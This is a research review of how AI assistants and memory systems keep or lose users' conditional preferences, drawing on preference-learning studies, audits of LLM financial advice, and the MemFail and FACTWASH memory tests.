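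This check could favour conditional rules. Suppose an assistant correctly recommends bonds ten times while an investor is building up her reserve, then wrongly recommends them once the reserve is full. The rule "prefers bonds" fits 10 of the 11 cases and "prefers shares" fits only one, so the system would reject a switch from the first to the second. The rule "prefers bonds until the reserve is full, then shares" fits all 11. The check works only if the assistant has stored her savings balance with each case.

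Noticing the problem is harder. In most of their experiments, Hyk and Saisubramanian set the threshold at 1.5 standard deviations below average accuracy. If an assistant is usually right 85% of the time, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, its accuracy has to fall below 73% before the model checks whether to ask the user. A missed condition that affects one task in twenty would lower accuracy only to about 80%, which is above the threshold.

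### CLIPR with 30 people

Thirty people aged 18 to 30 tried Adaptive CLIPR, GATE and CIPHER, which learns from a user's corrections. Adaptive CLIPR and GATE could begin with up to five open questions. The test had 55 household decisions, 14 of which resembled the sample tasks. The other 41 involved new objects or dietary limits, a different social setting or time, or situations outside the kitchen.

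The table compares the percentage of correct choices in this study with results from simulated users on the same decisions. The last column shows how well language models did with no information about the user. For CIPHER, the simulated rows give the better of two versions.

| Decisions | Users | Adaptive CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER | No information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | People | 84.0 | 69.5 | 61.4 | not reported |
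| Familiar | Simulated | 94.3 | 95.7 | 74.3 | 52.9 |
| Unfamiliar | People | 87.3 | 85.3 | 80.5 | not reported |
| Unfamiliar | Simulated | 97.6 | 96.6 | 93.7 | 78.0 |

With human participants, Adaptive CLIPR got about two more of the 14 familiar decisions right than GATE did, and less than one more of the 41 unfamiliar ones. The difference on unfamiliar decisions was not statistically significant. Models with no information about the user got 78% of the unfamiliar decisions right, so common sense probably explains much of every method's score on them.

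Adaptive CLIPR could ask further questions and revise its rules during the test, while GATE had only its opening conversation. Adaptive CLIPR's lead on familiar decisions therefore doesn't show that written rules are better than a transcript.

GATE scored 95.7% on familiar decisions with simulated users and 69.5% with people. The comparison isn't exact, because the simulated score is an average across five language models, while the study with people used only Claude Sonnet 4.5. Still, simulated users may have made GATE look considerably better than it is.

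Hyk and Saisubramanian used a fixed preference profile for all three methods so that changes of mind wouldn't affect the comparison, and they marked one answer to each decision as correct. The accuracy scores therefore appear to measure agreement with that profile rather than with each participant's own choices. In a separate question, 93.8% of participants said that the rules represented their true preferences, but the financial study is a reason to be cautious about such ratings. A user may agree with a general rule such as "always serve drinks cold" because she is thinking of one situation, like lunch.

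Some unfamiliar decisions kept the same options but changed the time or the company, which comes close to testing conditional preferences. However, the published scores combine all 41 decisions. Hyk and Saisubramanian assume that preferences are relatively stable and leave more complex, conditional preferences to future work.

### Decision trees for an assistive robot

In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) use a record with an explicit place for conditions. Their system sets how fast an assistive robot moves, how often it announces its actions and how far it stays from the user. They tested it with ten adults with paralysis, who watched videos of a robot preparing for a meal and commented on each phase in their own words.

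A language model first sorts the comments using a framework from occupational therapy, which helps it separate, for example, a physical limitation from a need to feel safe. It then writes a default for each setting, any exceptions, and a reason for each. If a user dislikes the robot coming close to her side, the default distance might be medium, with a large distance for approaches from the side. The model turns this into a tree of yes-or-no questions. In this example, the tree asks "Is the robot approaching the user's side?" and sets a large distance if the answer is yes and a medium one if it is no.

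When users comment on each phase separately, their comments can reveal a condition they never state. Someone who says "too fast" while the robot is approaching may not mind the same speed across the room. The model still has to infer whether the comment applies only to that phase. If it makes "slow" the default, the robot will move slowly everywhere.

The investor's savings rule would also fit a tree, as long as the system knew her balance.

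Shankar and colleagues checked several steps separately:

- Three occupational therapists rated the model's reasoning, and 93.3% of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5.
- Two experts traced all 42 of the preferences that the model had written down and found every one in the finished trees.
- A second language model scored the structure of ten candidate sets of trees for each user, so that the system could choose the best. In a test with 360 sets that contained deliberate errors, its scores were about 97% accurate.
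- The users reviewed the settings derived from their own comments, and about 87% of their ratings agreed that the settings were appropriate.
- The therapists also reviewed the final trees, and 90% of their ratings agreed that these were safe and matched the users' stated preferences.

The 42 out of 42 result shows that preferences can keep their conditions when converted into a strict format, but not that the model understood the original comments, because the experts began with preferences the model had written. The second model checked only the structure, such as whether every branch ended in a valid setting, so a tree that slowed the robot when it moved away from the user instead of towards her could still get a perfect score.

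The users never saw the robot follow their personal trees. Shankar and colleagues compared how much effort the methods took, but not how the robot behaved as a result. Commenting took an average of 6 minutes and 16 seconds. In half an hour of choosing between pairs of settings, participants completed about 41 of the 153 comparisons needed, and they found this much more tiring than commenting.

An ordinary questionnaire took only 4 minutes and 10 seconds. Participants gave their preferred settings in seven contexts, so the questionnaire collected conditional preferences directly. This may be the simplest solution for a robot with a few known situations, but the developer has to list those situations in advance.

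### Checking a record when the condition changes

The four studies kept different records and measured success in different ways.

| Study | Preference record | Main measures of success | Same person's choices compared as circumstances changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATE | Full transcript | Probability given to each participant's own answers | Partly: 28 bread scenarios, averaged together |
| Financial adviser | Short sentences by subject | Assigned preferences recovered; agreement with an expert's ranking | No |
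| CLIPR | Numbered rules | Choices that matched a fixed profile; participants' ratings | No: some decisions changed the setting, but with a fixed profile |
| Assistive robot | Decision trees | Preferences traced into the trees; ratings by users and therapists | No |

The necessary check is to reverse a stated condition and test whether the system's prediction changes along with the same person's choice. None of the four studies did this, though GATE came closest by comparing predictions with people's own judgments across many circumstances.

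Researchers could add a test of conditional preferences to an existing study with little extra work. After the interview, each participant would make the same choice twice, with one fact changed, and the system would predict both answers from its record of the interview. If the participant switches, a system whose record omits the condition will predict the same answer both times and get exactly one right. The test would also need pairs where the participant doesn't switch, to detect systems that invent conditions.

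People may still act differently in real circumstances than they said they would in imagined ones. A client who says she would buy shares if her reserve were full may hesitate once it is. To test this, researchers would have to interview people again after their savings had changed, along with others whose savings had not. Without that second group, a study could mistake ordinary variation in people's answers, like that in the Berlin survey, for an effect of the change in savings.

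## Audits of which client facts drive a model's advice

Researchers can audit a model's advice without recruiting anyone by giving it written client profiles. Because the profiles include every detail the model needs, the audit skips the interview, where Takayanagi and colleagues found that preferences were often missed. Varying the details across hundreds of profiles shows which ones change the advice.

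### From client profiles to a concentration score

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) generated 1,000 fictional client profiles that included age, income, savings, debt, investment experience, the number of years the money would stay invested, and a stated risk tolerance from conservative to aggressive. They used Latin hypercube sampling, which draws evenly from the whole range of each detail and keeps the details nearly uncorrelated. Among real clients, older people tend to have more savings, so it's hard to tell which one a model responded to. In this sample, the correlation between age and savings was only 0.025. The drawback is that some of the clients are unlikely, such as 25-year-olds with millions in savings.

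Four OpenAI models divided each client's money among 20 products, from savings accounts and government bonds to index funds and cryptocurrency. Ross and Lo grouped the products into seven classes. For each class they fitted a surrogate, a simpler model that predicts the language model's allocation from the client's details. They tried a linear regression and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and kept whichever predicted better. If even the better one predicts poorly, it isn't a reliable guide to which details mattered.

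In a random forest, a detail is important if splitting clients by it greatly reduces the variation in their allocations. Ross and Lo scaled the importance scores to add up to 1, then combined these shares, s₁ to sₖ, into a measure called feature concentration:

FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

Suppose a surrogate uses four details with shares of 0.80, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. The concentration is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.655. Four equal shares would give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, the lowest possible value for four details. If one detail had a share of 1, the concentration would be 1.

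### How far risk tolerance outweighs other facts

The surrogate explained 88% of the variation in GPT-4o's allocation to equities (shares and share funds). Stated risk tolerance accounted for 88.2% of the importance, and age, income, savings, time horizon and all other factors together accounted for 11.8%. The concentration of importance was 0.780.

Ross and Lo report in summary that risk tolerance had 57–88% of the importance across most models, but their detailed results for equities and bonds fit that range only for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Nano. The table shows this share with and without web search.

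| Model | Equities | Equities, with search | Bonds | Bonds, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2 | 80.8 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9 | 61.8 | 57.6 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5 | 62.5 | 38.9 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3 | 51.1 | 51.9 | 43.1 |

GPT-5.4 gave more even weight to the client facts than GPT-4o did, and its allocation to cash depended most on the client's liquid assets. This is closer to what the investor with the savings threshold needs, although the split between shares and bonds still depended most on risk tolerance.

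High concentration can be reasonable. GPT-4o's use of tax-advantaged accounts depended mainly on whether the client had an education goal. One of the 20 products was a college savings plan, which is of little use to clients without that goal.

Web search helped unevenly. For GPT-4o, it reduced concentration by 65% for cash and 45% for tax-advantaged accounts. Ross and Lo report a 16% increase for equities, but this conflicts with their own table, where risk tolerance has 80.8% of the importance. That limits concentration to at most 0.808² + 0.192² ≈ 0.69, which is below the original 0.78. For GPT-5.4 Mini, search made risk tolerance more important for both equities and bonds. Search also made the portfolios from all three GPT-5.4 models more alike across clients. The audit required the models to search. When search was merely available, the models never used it, and when encouraged to search,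 they did so for only 0.7% of profiles.

Other studies suggest that the problem extends beyond these four models. *Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice* (Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich, 2023) found that GPT-4's portfolios reflected risk tolerance but were "rather insensitive to the investment horizon". *One Advisor for the Whole World?* gave several leading models the same portfolio problem in the languages of 21 countries. The models did not account for a household's balance sheet even when the prompt stated it. Their advice was also nearly the same in every country, although their explanations referred to local conditions. An explanation that mentions a client's savings is therefore weak evidence that those savings affected the advice.

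In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles and reached the more favourable conclusion that the models could generally give suitable advice. However, the profiles differed in risk preference, home country, sustainability preference, gender and investment experience, so the test provides little evidence of how savings or time horizon affect the advice.

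### Why high concentration doesn't prove that a condition was lost

The right portfolio for an "aggressive" client depends on the client's circumstances. Someone who calls himself aggressive might hold mostly shares in a pension he won't touch for 30 years, but very few in a house deposit he needs in two. A model that recommends nearly the same portfolio for both has failed to account for when he needs the money. The same weakness would hurt the investor if her record contains "prefers low risk" and the model relies mainly on that label, because adding her balance of 18,000 to the prompt may not lead the model to recommend shares.

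Feature concentration can't confirm this because it ranks the inputs without testing how they combine. The table shows the percentage of shares that three invented advisers would recommend to four equally common types of client.

| Client | Reserve adds the same for everyone | Reserve matters more to aggressive clients | Reserve lowers the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, full reserve | 70 | 75 | 45 |
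| Aggressive, no full reserve | 45 | 40 | 70 |
| Conservative, full reserve | 30 | 20 | 5 |
| Conservative, no full reserve | 5 | 15 | 30 |

For all three advisers, a decision tree that splits these clients by attitude and then by reserve assigns 72% of the importance to attitude and 28% to the reserve, so the concentration of importance is also the same, at about 0.60. However, only the second adviser changes how it treats an "aggressive" attitude depending on the reserve, and the third recommends more shares to clients with smaller reserves.

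Testing whether the effect of savings depends on risk tolerance would require comparing that effect between aggressive and conservative clients. Ross and Lo's 1,000 profiles should already contain enough data to do this. The measured importance of risk tolerance also depends on how much it varies in the sample. If nearly every client had been moderate, risk tolerance would have had a smaller share of the measured importance for the same model.

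*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that other facts do affect advice. The researchers had about 1,000 American adults write prompts about saving and investing, and used these prompts to simulate people who follow GPT-5.2's advice throughout their lives. The recommended share of equities fell with age after 45. Prompts that mentioned an uncertain economy led to more saving and fewer equities. Results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra.

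This doesn't contradict Ross and Lo, since age can lower the average recommendation while risk tolerance explains most of the differences between clients. But GPT-5.2 also relied on rules of thumb, such as round-number savings rates and fixed withdrawals in retirement. After a job loss, it recommended sharp spending cuts even to people with enough accessible savings to avoid them. The advice did not reflect those savings, which should have mattered most. A more detailed prompt that referred to lifetime planning reduced the problem.

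### The same client with two answers

An audit can also show how much a model's advice depends on a single answer. Many people in the American panel changed their answer to the four-level risk question between 2007 and 2009, and Bakshi and colleagues measured how such changes affect the advice. They drew 800 households from the panel and wrote two prompts for each. Both prompts gave the same age, education, income, net worth and financial assets, so only the risk answer could differ.

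Seven models from five companies recommended what percentage of the household's financial assets to hold in stocks. Depending on the model, the two recommendations differed by an average of 10 to 16 percentage points across all households, including the many that gave the same answer both times. Among households that changed their answer, the average difference was 24 to 35 points. Repeating an identical prompt moved the advice by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so most of the difference came from the answer. For a household with $37,000 in financial assets, a 30-point change means moving about $11,000.

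Advice should respond to a risk answer to some extent. To estimate how much, Bakshi and colleagues combined the answer with what the household's other facts predict:

estimated attitude = prediction + λ × (answer − prediction)

Here λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²), where ρ is the correlation between a person's two answers and R² is the share of the variation in answers that the other facts explain. With ρ at 0.47 and R² at 0.21, λ is about 0.33. If a client's other facts predict level 2 but she answers 3, the adviser should treat her attitude as about 2.33.

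By this standard, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as it should have. This estimate treats every change in an answer as error and assumes that a model's response when told "this answer is very reliable" shows how it would respond to a person's true attitude. If the answers were much more reliable, with a correlation of 0.8, the advice of six models would still move 1.3 to 1.5 times as far as it should, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be close to the standard.

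The formula could also mislead an adviser about the investor. She might choose a low level of risk with 11,000 saved and a higher one with 18,000. Treating this change as error would discount how her choice depends on her savings, which the adviser needs to follow. The audit can't detect such cases because it held each household's finances at their 2007 values.

### Absolute rules in the response to a rating

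In a part of the audit that comes closer to testing conditions, Bakshi and colleagues submitted each of 100 households from a later survey 11 times, once with each possible risk rating from 0 to 10. At a rating of 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any household, whatever its age or wealth, so they effectively treated a 0 as an absolute rule against stocks.

Age changed how much the other ratings affected the advice. Averaged over the seven models, each extra rating point added 8.4 percentage points of stocks for clients under 40 and 5.2 for those aged 60 or over. At a rating of 10, the recommended share of stocks was 85% for the younger group and 55% for the older group.

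Wealth had no such effect. Each point on the scale added 6.4 to 6.9 percentage points in the poorest, middle and richest thirds. This is more direct evidence than feature concentration that wealth doesn't affect how closely the models follow a stated attitude. It still doesn't test the investor's condition, because net worth differs from the number of months of expenses a person could cover in cash.

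### Warning the model or asking the client

Bakshi and colleagues then tried to make the advice steadier by adding a warning that risk answers are unreliable. This reduced the changes for most models, but it also moved advice for cautious clients towards the middle. Clients who had said they would take no financial risk were advised to hold 22% in stocks instead of 4%. If a client meant that answer as a firm limit, the warning causes the model to override it.

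Asking the client worked better in a scripted test with 200 households. Each client's new answer was one level away from their previous one, and the adviser asked whether the difference was a deliberate change, a misunderstanding or uncertainty. Some clients said they had made a mistake, while others confirmed that their attitude had changed. The table shows how many percentage points the advice moved, averaged over the seven models.

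| What had happened | Advice given at once | With the warning | After the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client had made a mistake | 33.5 | 17.8 | 1.9 |
| The client's attitude had changed | 33.2 | 17.5 | 36.8 |

The warning reduced the model's response to mistakes and to real changes about equally, because it gave the model no way to tell them apart. The question almost removed the response to mistakes and fully preserved the response to real changes. Putting the question and reply into a single prompt worked nearly as well, so the improvement came from the information, not from the conversation.

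This is a best case, since the replies were clear and the researchers supplied the question. None of them described a change in circumstances, but the investor might answer, "I feel the same about risk, but my reserve is full now." An assistant could invite that reply by also asking whether anything in her situation had changed.

Bakshi and colleagues conclude that developers should routinely test advisers with repeated answers from the same person. They recommend asking the client a follow-up question rather than silently correcting her, because she should be the one to state how much risk she is willing to take. They don't claim that the models give worse advice than people or that the changes harm clients.

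### What fills the gap when a client leaves something out

The profiles in these audits always included a risk attitude. Real users often leave it out, along with their savings or time horizon, so the model has to assume the missing facts.

Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) tried to measure these assumptions in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*. They told GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 to imagine being an individual investor, then gave them a seven-question risk questionnaire from Charles Schwab. They repeated this 100 times per model, then again with descriptions of the investor such as "risk-averse" or "below average wealth". The table shows average risk scores, with higher scores meaning more tolerance for risk.

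| Description in the prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual investor | 24.7 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| Risk-averse | 11.4 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| Risk-seeking | 39.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 |
| Below-average wealth | 13.2 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Above-average wealth | 29.6 | 31.0 | 30.8 |

With no other description, GPT-4o answered as a moderately aggressive investor and the other two models answered as moderate investors. Below-average wealth lowered the scores about as much as the word "risk-averse" did. Some of that effect is reasonable, because the questionnaire also covers investment knowledge and past investments. But it resembles the error in the investor's record, where a limit set by her savings was recorded as a personality trait.

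The models also assumed a long time horizon, choosing an investment period of more than five years in 293 of the 300 runs without a further description. A user who forgets to mention that she needs the money in two years could get advice meant for a long-term investor. The assumed horizon also depended on the risk label, with "risk-seeking" producing Gemini's shortest horizon but GPT-4o's longest. These are older models, and answering a questionnaire in character isn't the same as advising someone, so the scores are only a rough guide to what current assistants assume when a user leaves something out.

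Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tested six newer models and 100 people on flying a simulated drone, prioritising patients and investing a portfolio. In each task, the model or person rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which the researchers placed on a five-point scale from cautious to aggressive. Comparing decisions made at the same danger rating separates willingness to take risks from misjudgment of the danger.

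Five of the six models kept the same order from most cautious to most aggressive in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the most aggressive in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. With Grok 4 included, the drone ranking agreed only weakly with the others, so the evidence for a general risk attitude is limited. The models also clustered in a narrow part of the human range. Six models would usually span a narrower range than 100 people simply because there are fewer of them, but if the clustering is real, a default will suit unusually cautious or bold users badly.

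Other comparisons suggest that models are often more cautious than people. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that two models were more risk-averse than the people they simulated, and that their predictions were less accurate in Chinese than in English. According to King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), most models in a recent study recommended safer portfolios than professional advisers did. The investor's assistant might therefore have kept her in bonds even without its misleading note.

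A model may also infer a user's attitude to risk from who the user seems to be. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave two small open models descriptions of 400 invented people. When asked directly, the models labelled 94.5% and 90% of the women risk-averse, but only 24.5% and 16% of the men. The gap was much smaller when the models had to invest $10 for each person. One model put an average of $6.33 into shares for men and $5.11 for women, and the other put in $7.13 and $6.50. In a series of gambles, the researchers found no significant difference between men and women.

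Liu and colleagues consider the direct labels accurate because surveys find that women are more risk-averse than men on average. But an average difference doesn't justify giving nearly every woman the same label, and invented people have no true attitudes to check the labels against. The researchers then used such labels to train the models to express matching attitudes in harder tasks, which risks spreading the stereotype to more decisions.

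Stated gender affects a more capable model, GPT-5.2, too. Choukhmane and colleagues added labels such as "I am a man" to prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender. The model recommended more diversified equities when the same prompt carried a male label. The label accounted for about a third of the gap between the advice given to men and women, and the rest came from differences in what they wrote. Labels for race left the recommendations essentially unchanged.

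A developer could measure what an assistant assumes by leaving one fact out of a profile and finding which stated value of that fact leads to the same advice. If omitting the investor's savings produces the same portfolio as stating a full reserve, the assistant is assuming that her condition has been met. It should then ask for her savings balance before recommending shares.

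## Tests of whether conditions survive summaries and stored memories

An assistant that knows the investor's savings balance still needs the rule linking that balance to her preference. If its record has been shortened to "prefers low risk", the assistant won't know that she now wants shares, even if it learns that she has 18,000. Researchers test for this loss by stating a condition, letting a memory system store it, and checking what remains.

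MemFail, by Garg and colleagues, is the most direct test of whether conditions survive summaries and stored memories. It has five sets of questions about different memory problems, and two of them, the easy and hard versions of Conditional-Facts, are about conditions.

### How MemFail traces an error to a step

Each version has 100 questions. Each question is based on a rule that a character does something only under a certain condition, such as a time of day, a kind of weather, a mood or the presence of other people. A language model writes a short essay about the character that includes the rule among several unrelated facts, and the memory system receives each essay in a separate conversation. In a new conversation, the researchers ask whether the character would do it in a particular situation. The memory system supplies the stored entries that seem most relevant, and GPT-5 mini answers.

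In the easy version, one sentence states the whole rule, so a system can succeed by copying it. In the hard version, the rule is spread over three non-adjacent sentences. One essay says that Gideon paints tiny sailboats inside used teacups. Later it says that he collects childhood keepsakes, which make him nostalgic when they resurface, and later still that he usually paints the sailboats in those moods. The essay is not allowed to contain "if", "unless", "only when" or similar words.

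Real users often talk like this. The investor might say in one message that she is building up a reserve and in another that shares make her nervous at the moment, without ever saying "until".

A language model then judges each result in four steps and stops at the first failure:

1. The storage check looks for any trace of the rule in the system's memory.
2. The summary check asks whether the stored version preserves the details needed to apply the rule. "In the evening" fails as a version of "after 5pm".
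3. The retrieval check asks whether the right entries reached the model that answered.
4. The reasoning check asks whether that model used them correctly.

If the investor's assistant stored nothing about her investments, the error is in storage. If it stored only "prefers low risk", the error is in the summary, which dropped the condition. If the full rule is in memory but the assistant sees only "is building up savings", the error is in retrieval. If the assistant sees the full rule and her balance of 18,000 and still recommends bonds, the error is in reasoning.

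The boundaries between these categories are less clear in practice. The table shows three published examples.

| Rule | What the memory said | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel watches birds only on the kitchen windowsill | Pixel is often drawn to the perch at the kitchen window | Storage |
| Captain Aurelio recites a proverb only when someone offers him black tea | He has a proverb ritual, loosely linked to a cup | Summary |
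| Nacho the dog barks his four-minute routine only from the upstairs balcony | He usually begins the routine from the balcony | Reasoning |

All three memories lost the word "only", yet the examples appear under three different headings. The grading instructions partly explain this. Garg and colleagues describe the storage check as permissive, but under the instructions for the easy version, a rule counts as stored only if its condition is present. A system that drops the whole condition when summarising can therefore get a storage error. Measuring how often conditions survive requires adding storage and summary errors together and examining the reasoning errors too.

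### How Thorne's threshold disappeared

Another character, Thorne, makes small clockwork automatons, but begins a new one "only when his motivation is 8 out of 10 or higher". When the researchers asked about him later, the system supplied two entries. In one, he builds tiny automatons and tests each until it ticks with a personality. In the other, he keeps a motivation chart on the workshop wall, with stickers for weeks when his focus spikes.

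The question was whether he would start an automaton now, with his motivation at about 5 out of 10. The correct answer was no. The model answered that he probably wouldn't begin a full new build but might tinker.

The two entries keep colourful details such as the stickers but omit the number and the link between the chart and the building. The model's answer still leans in the right direction, perhaps because most people would guess that someone with middling motivation is less likely to start a big project. That guess stops helping near the threshold. The rule gives different answers at 7 out of 10 and at 8, but nothing in the two entries would lead the model to do the same.

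An assistant with the note "more open to shares when savings are healthy" might correctly recommend bonds when the investor's reserve is 2,000 and shares when it is 40,000, but it would have to guess at 17,000. A good test of a stored threshold therefore uses values just below and just above it.

A condition can also survive in memory without reaching the model. Amara writes postcards to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. The system had stored enough to recover this condition, but the entry it retrieved recorded only that she writes them "during certain visits to places". When the researchers asked whether she would write one from a coastal resort, the model answered "maybe". The words "certain visits" show that a condition exists, so a cautious assistant could have searched again or asked the user.

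### How the memory systems compared

Garg and colleagues tested four open-source systems:

- Mem0 extracts short facts, and a language model decides whether to add, update or delete entries.
- A-MEM writes longer descriptive notes and links related ones.
- StructMem builds a graph, in which entries for people, things and events are connected by labelled links.
- SimpleMem keeps a flat list of entries. The paper describes it in one place as compressing conversations and in another as storing them word for word.

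They compared these with a baseline, Verbatim-RAG, that stores each conversation whole and retrieves the ones closest in meaning to the question. It never shortens the conversations, so it can't make storage or summary errors.

No system was best at everything. StructMem did well on conditional questions, plausibly because a graph can link a habit to its circumstance, but it did very badly when a question required several preferences of the same kind, such as all the hats a person likes to wear. Mem0 showed the opposite pattern. In the hard version of Conditional-Facts, all four systems compressed too much and either altered the message or removed precise details.

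Retrieving more entries made little difference where summary errors were the main problem, because the missing words were no longer in memory. Storing more text per entry generally helped in the hard version.

Using a stronger language model inside the memory system did not improve accuracy on most tasks and sometimes lowered it. The stronger models could write wordy entries that cluttered the context of the model answering the question. Garg and colleagues conclude that the systems' architecture limits them more than the model's intelligence does.

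That conclusion may be too strong for conditions. Three of the four internal models tested (GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) are small, and the fourth was a version of Gemini 3.1. With 100 questions, a score near 50% also has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the test could miss a moderate improvement. Still, the result suggests that developers shouldn't expect the next model upgrade to fix a memory system that prompts the model to write short facts.

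The verbatim baseline did best on Conditional-Facts and worst on questions that required combining scattered facts. Without summaries, nothing links related facts or puts them into similar words, which makes it harder to retrieve all of them. Across all tests, the baseline often beat at least one of the four systems but almost never all four.

Retrieving more essays also uses more of the context window. The essays average 130 tokens in the easy version and 189 in the hard one, where a token is a word or part of a word. Five essays therefore take about 650 or 945 tokens, and 20 take about 2,600 or 3,780. Real conversations can be many times longer than these essays.

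### Limits of the questions

A model that always answered "no" would be right on 68 of the 100 easy questions and 51 of the hard ones, so raw accuracy in the easy version would be a poor measure of memory. The four-step grading largely solves this, because a correct "no" gets no credit if the condition is missing from memory or from the retrieved entries. The judge is also told to expect a "no" to cite the condition.

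The uneven split still means that only 32 of the easy version's questions test whether the system recognises that a condition has been met, which the investor's assistant failed to do.

Another problem is the meaning of "only". Under one rule, Marek gives his carved wooden coin only to people he has been friends with for at least seven years. Someone who has known him for eight years asks whether he will give them the coin. The expected answer is yes, and Garg and colleagues count "Probably — but not guaranteed" as a reasoning error. But the rule sets a minimum for getting the coin and doesn't guarantee one to everyone who meets it, so the model's answer is arguably better than the expected one.

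The instruction "Only buy shares once I have six months saved" forbids buying shares earlier, but it doesn't tell the assistant to put every later bonus into shares. An assistant trained to treat "only when" as "whenever" would do so without permission.

Garg and colleagues attribute any gap in performance between the easy and hard versions to the rule being spread over several sentences, because both versions use the same characters and conditions. But the questions can't all be the same, since the answer is "yes" to 32 of them in one version and 49 in the other. The hard essays also use less definite language. If an essay says that Gideon usually paints in wistful moods, it doesn't support a confident "no" to the question of whether he will paint on a cheerful day.

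The biggest uncertainty is how well the results carry over from fictional habits to users' preferences. The researchers chose arbitrary rules so that nobody could guess them from common sense. The investor's condition has an obvious purpose, so an assistant might reconstruct part of it from "is building up an emergency fund". A memory system designed to record facts about its user may also be less likely to save a fictional craftsman's motivation than the user's own instructions. Both points suggest that the test exaggerates the problem.

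In other ways the test is easier than real use. Each question states the relevant circumstance, such as Thorne's motivation that day, whereas the investor asks about her bonus without mentioning her balance. The essays are also only a few sentences long, and each character has a single rule that never changes.

Paired questions, like those suggested above for studies with people, would remove the advantage of always answering "no". Researchers could ask about each character once with the condition met and once with it unmet, and give credit only if both answers are right.

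### Hearsay stored as fact

Memory systems also lose other words that limit a claim. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) studies notes that preserve a claim but omit who said it, how sure they were or when it was true. In the paper's opening example, someone tells an assistant that they heard Alice was promoted this morning. The assistant records that Alice became an administrator on 3 August 2026, and a later agent gives her access she isn't entitled to. The investor's note similarly keeps the main point and drops the part that limits it.

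Kwon's software, also called FACTWASH, compares a note with its source using seven checks, one of which looks for a dropped "if". Several checks rely on word lists. Kwon expected these lists to work well for negation and conditions, because English has few words for them, and less well for doubt and attribution, which people can express in many ways. The table shows how well the lists found these words in sentences that other researchers had labelled. Precision is the share of the software's detections that were correct, and recall is the share of labelled cases that it found.

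| Type of wording | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 89 | 94 |
| Conditions | 61 | 67 |
| Doubt | 89 | 66 |
| Attribution | 91 | 49 |

The prediction held for negation but only weakly for conditions. Adding words to the list didn't help, because the same words often have other meanings. "We tested if it held" uses "if" to mean "whether", and "subject to change" usually describes something that may change rather than a condition. The investor's sentence would be difficult too, since "once" introduces a condition in "once I have six months of expenses saved" but not in "I once owned shares". Even a perfect word list would only detect that a condition is missing, so it wouldn't catch a threshold that had changed from 18,000 to 8,000.

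Kwon examined memories that a language model had written from business emails to see how often such losses happen. Of 94 usable memories, 29 were bad, but only 2 of those had lost a doubt, source, negation or similar qualifier, while the other 27 contained wrong, invented or inferred claims. Among memories from a separate collection of conversations built around hearsay, 11 of the 20 bad ones had lost such a qualifier.

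The 7% and 55% figures are shares of the bad notes, although Kwon's later paper describes them as shares of all notes. They also come from one labeller, who labelled 40 notes twice and gave the same label both times for only 28. The figures show that the problem depends heavily on the material, but they don't give a rate for conditions. The risk for an investment assistant depends on how often clients state conditions, which may be far more often than office workers do in emails.

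Kwon also tested an unmodified copy of Mem0, one of the systems in MemFail. Mem0 stored notes for eight of the ten pieces of hearsay it received, and the software flagged five of the eight. A rumour that Alice had administrator access after a reorganisation became a statement that she had been promoted around late July or early August, a date that was not in the original. The software also wrongly flagged one of five notes from confident sources, so five out of eight is only a rough estimate.

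A simpler safeguard is to ask a second language model whether a note would mislead someone. In a test on 44 notes, 20 of which a person had labelled as misleading, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 6 of them and Claude Sonnet 5 caught 10. Their explanation was often that the note captured the core fact. A model checking the investor's record could make the same mistake, because "prefers low risk" does capture the core of what she wanted at the time.

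The judges may do better with a narrower question than Kwon's, which was only whether the note would mislead a reader. A developer could ask, "Does the original say when this preference applies, and does the note say the same?" Haiku did catch 24 of 26 misleading notes whose wording Kwon had deliberately made unusual, so the broad question works when the missing doubt is conspicuous.

### Whether labelled fields help

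A later paper, *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026), tests a possible remedy. It hypothesizes that a model shortening a note removes what looks like phrasing and keeps what looks like content. A doubt in brackets looks like phrasing, so writing it as a separate labelled field should protect it. For example, a note might say that a patient is allergic to penicillin, then have labelled lines for the source (the patient's adult son) and the certainty (reported, not confirmed against records).

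Kwon wrote 60 claims, each in a bracketed and a labelled version with the same content. A model then had to compress eight notes, one of these and seven unrelated ones, into at most 25 or 12 words. Another copy of the model saw only the compressed text and judged whether it presented the claim as fact, with some qualification, or not at all. The table shows how often the qualification survived.

| Original form | Claude Haiku 4.5 (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (%) |
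|---|---|---|
| Labelled fields | 30.3 | 56.1 |
| Brackets | 14.4 | 40.8 |

The labelled version did about 15 points better with both models. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims and published a prediction before testing them on Haiku. The labelled version again did better, by about 16 points. In an earlier experiment with only ten claims, labelling had no clear effect, and the models misleadingly appeared to differ.

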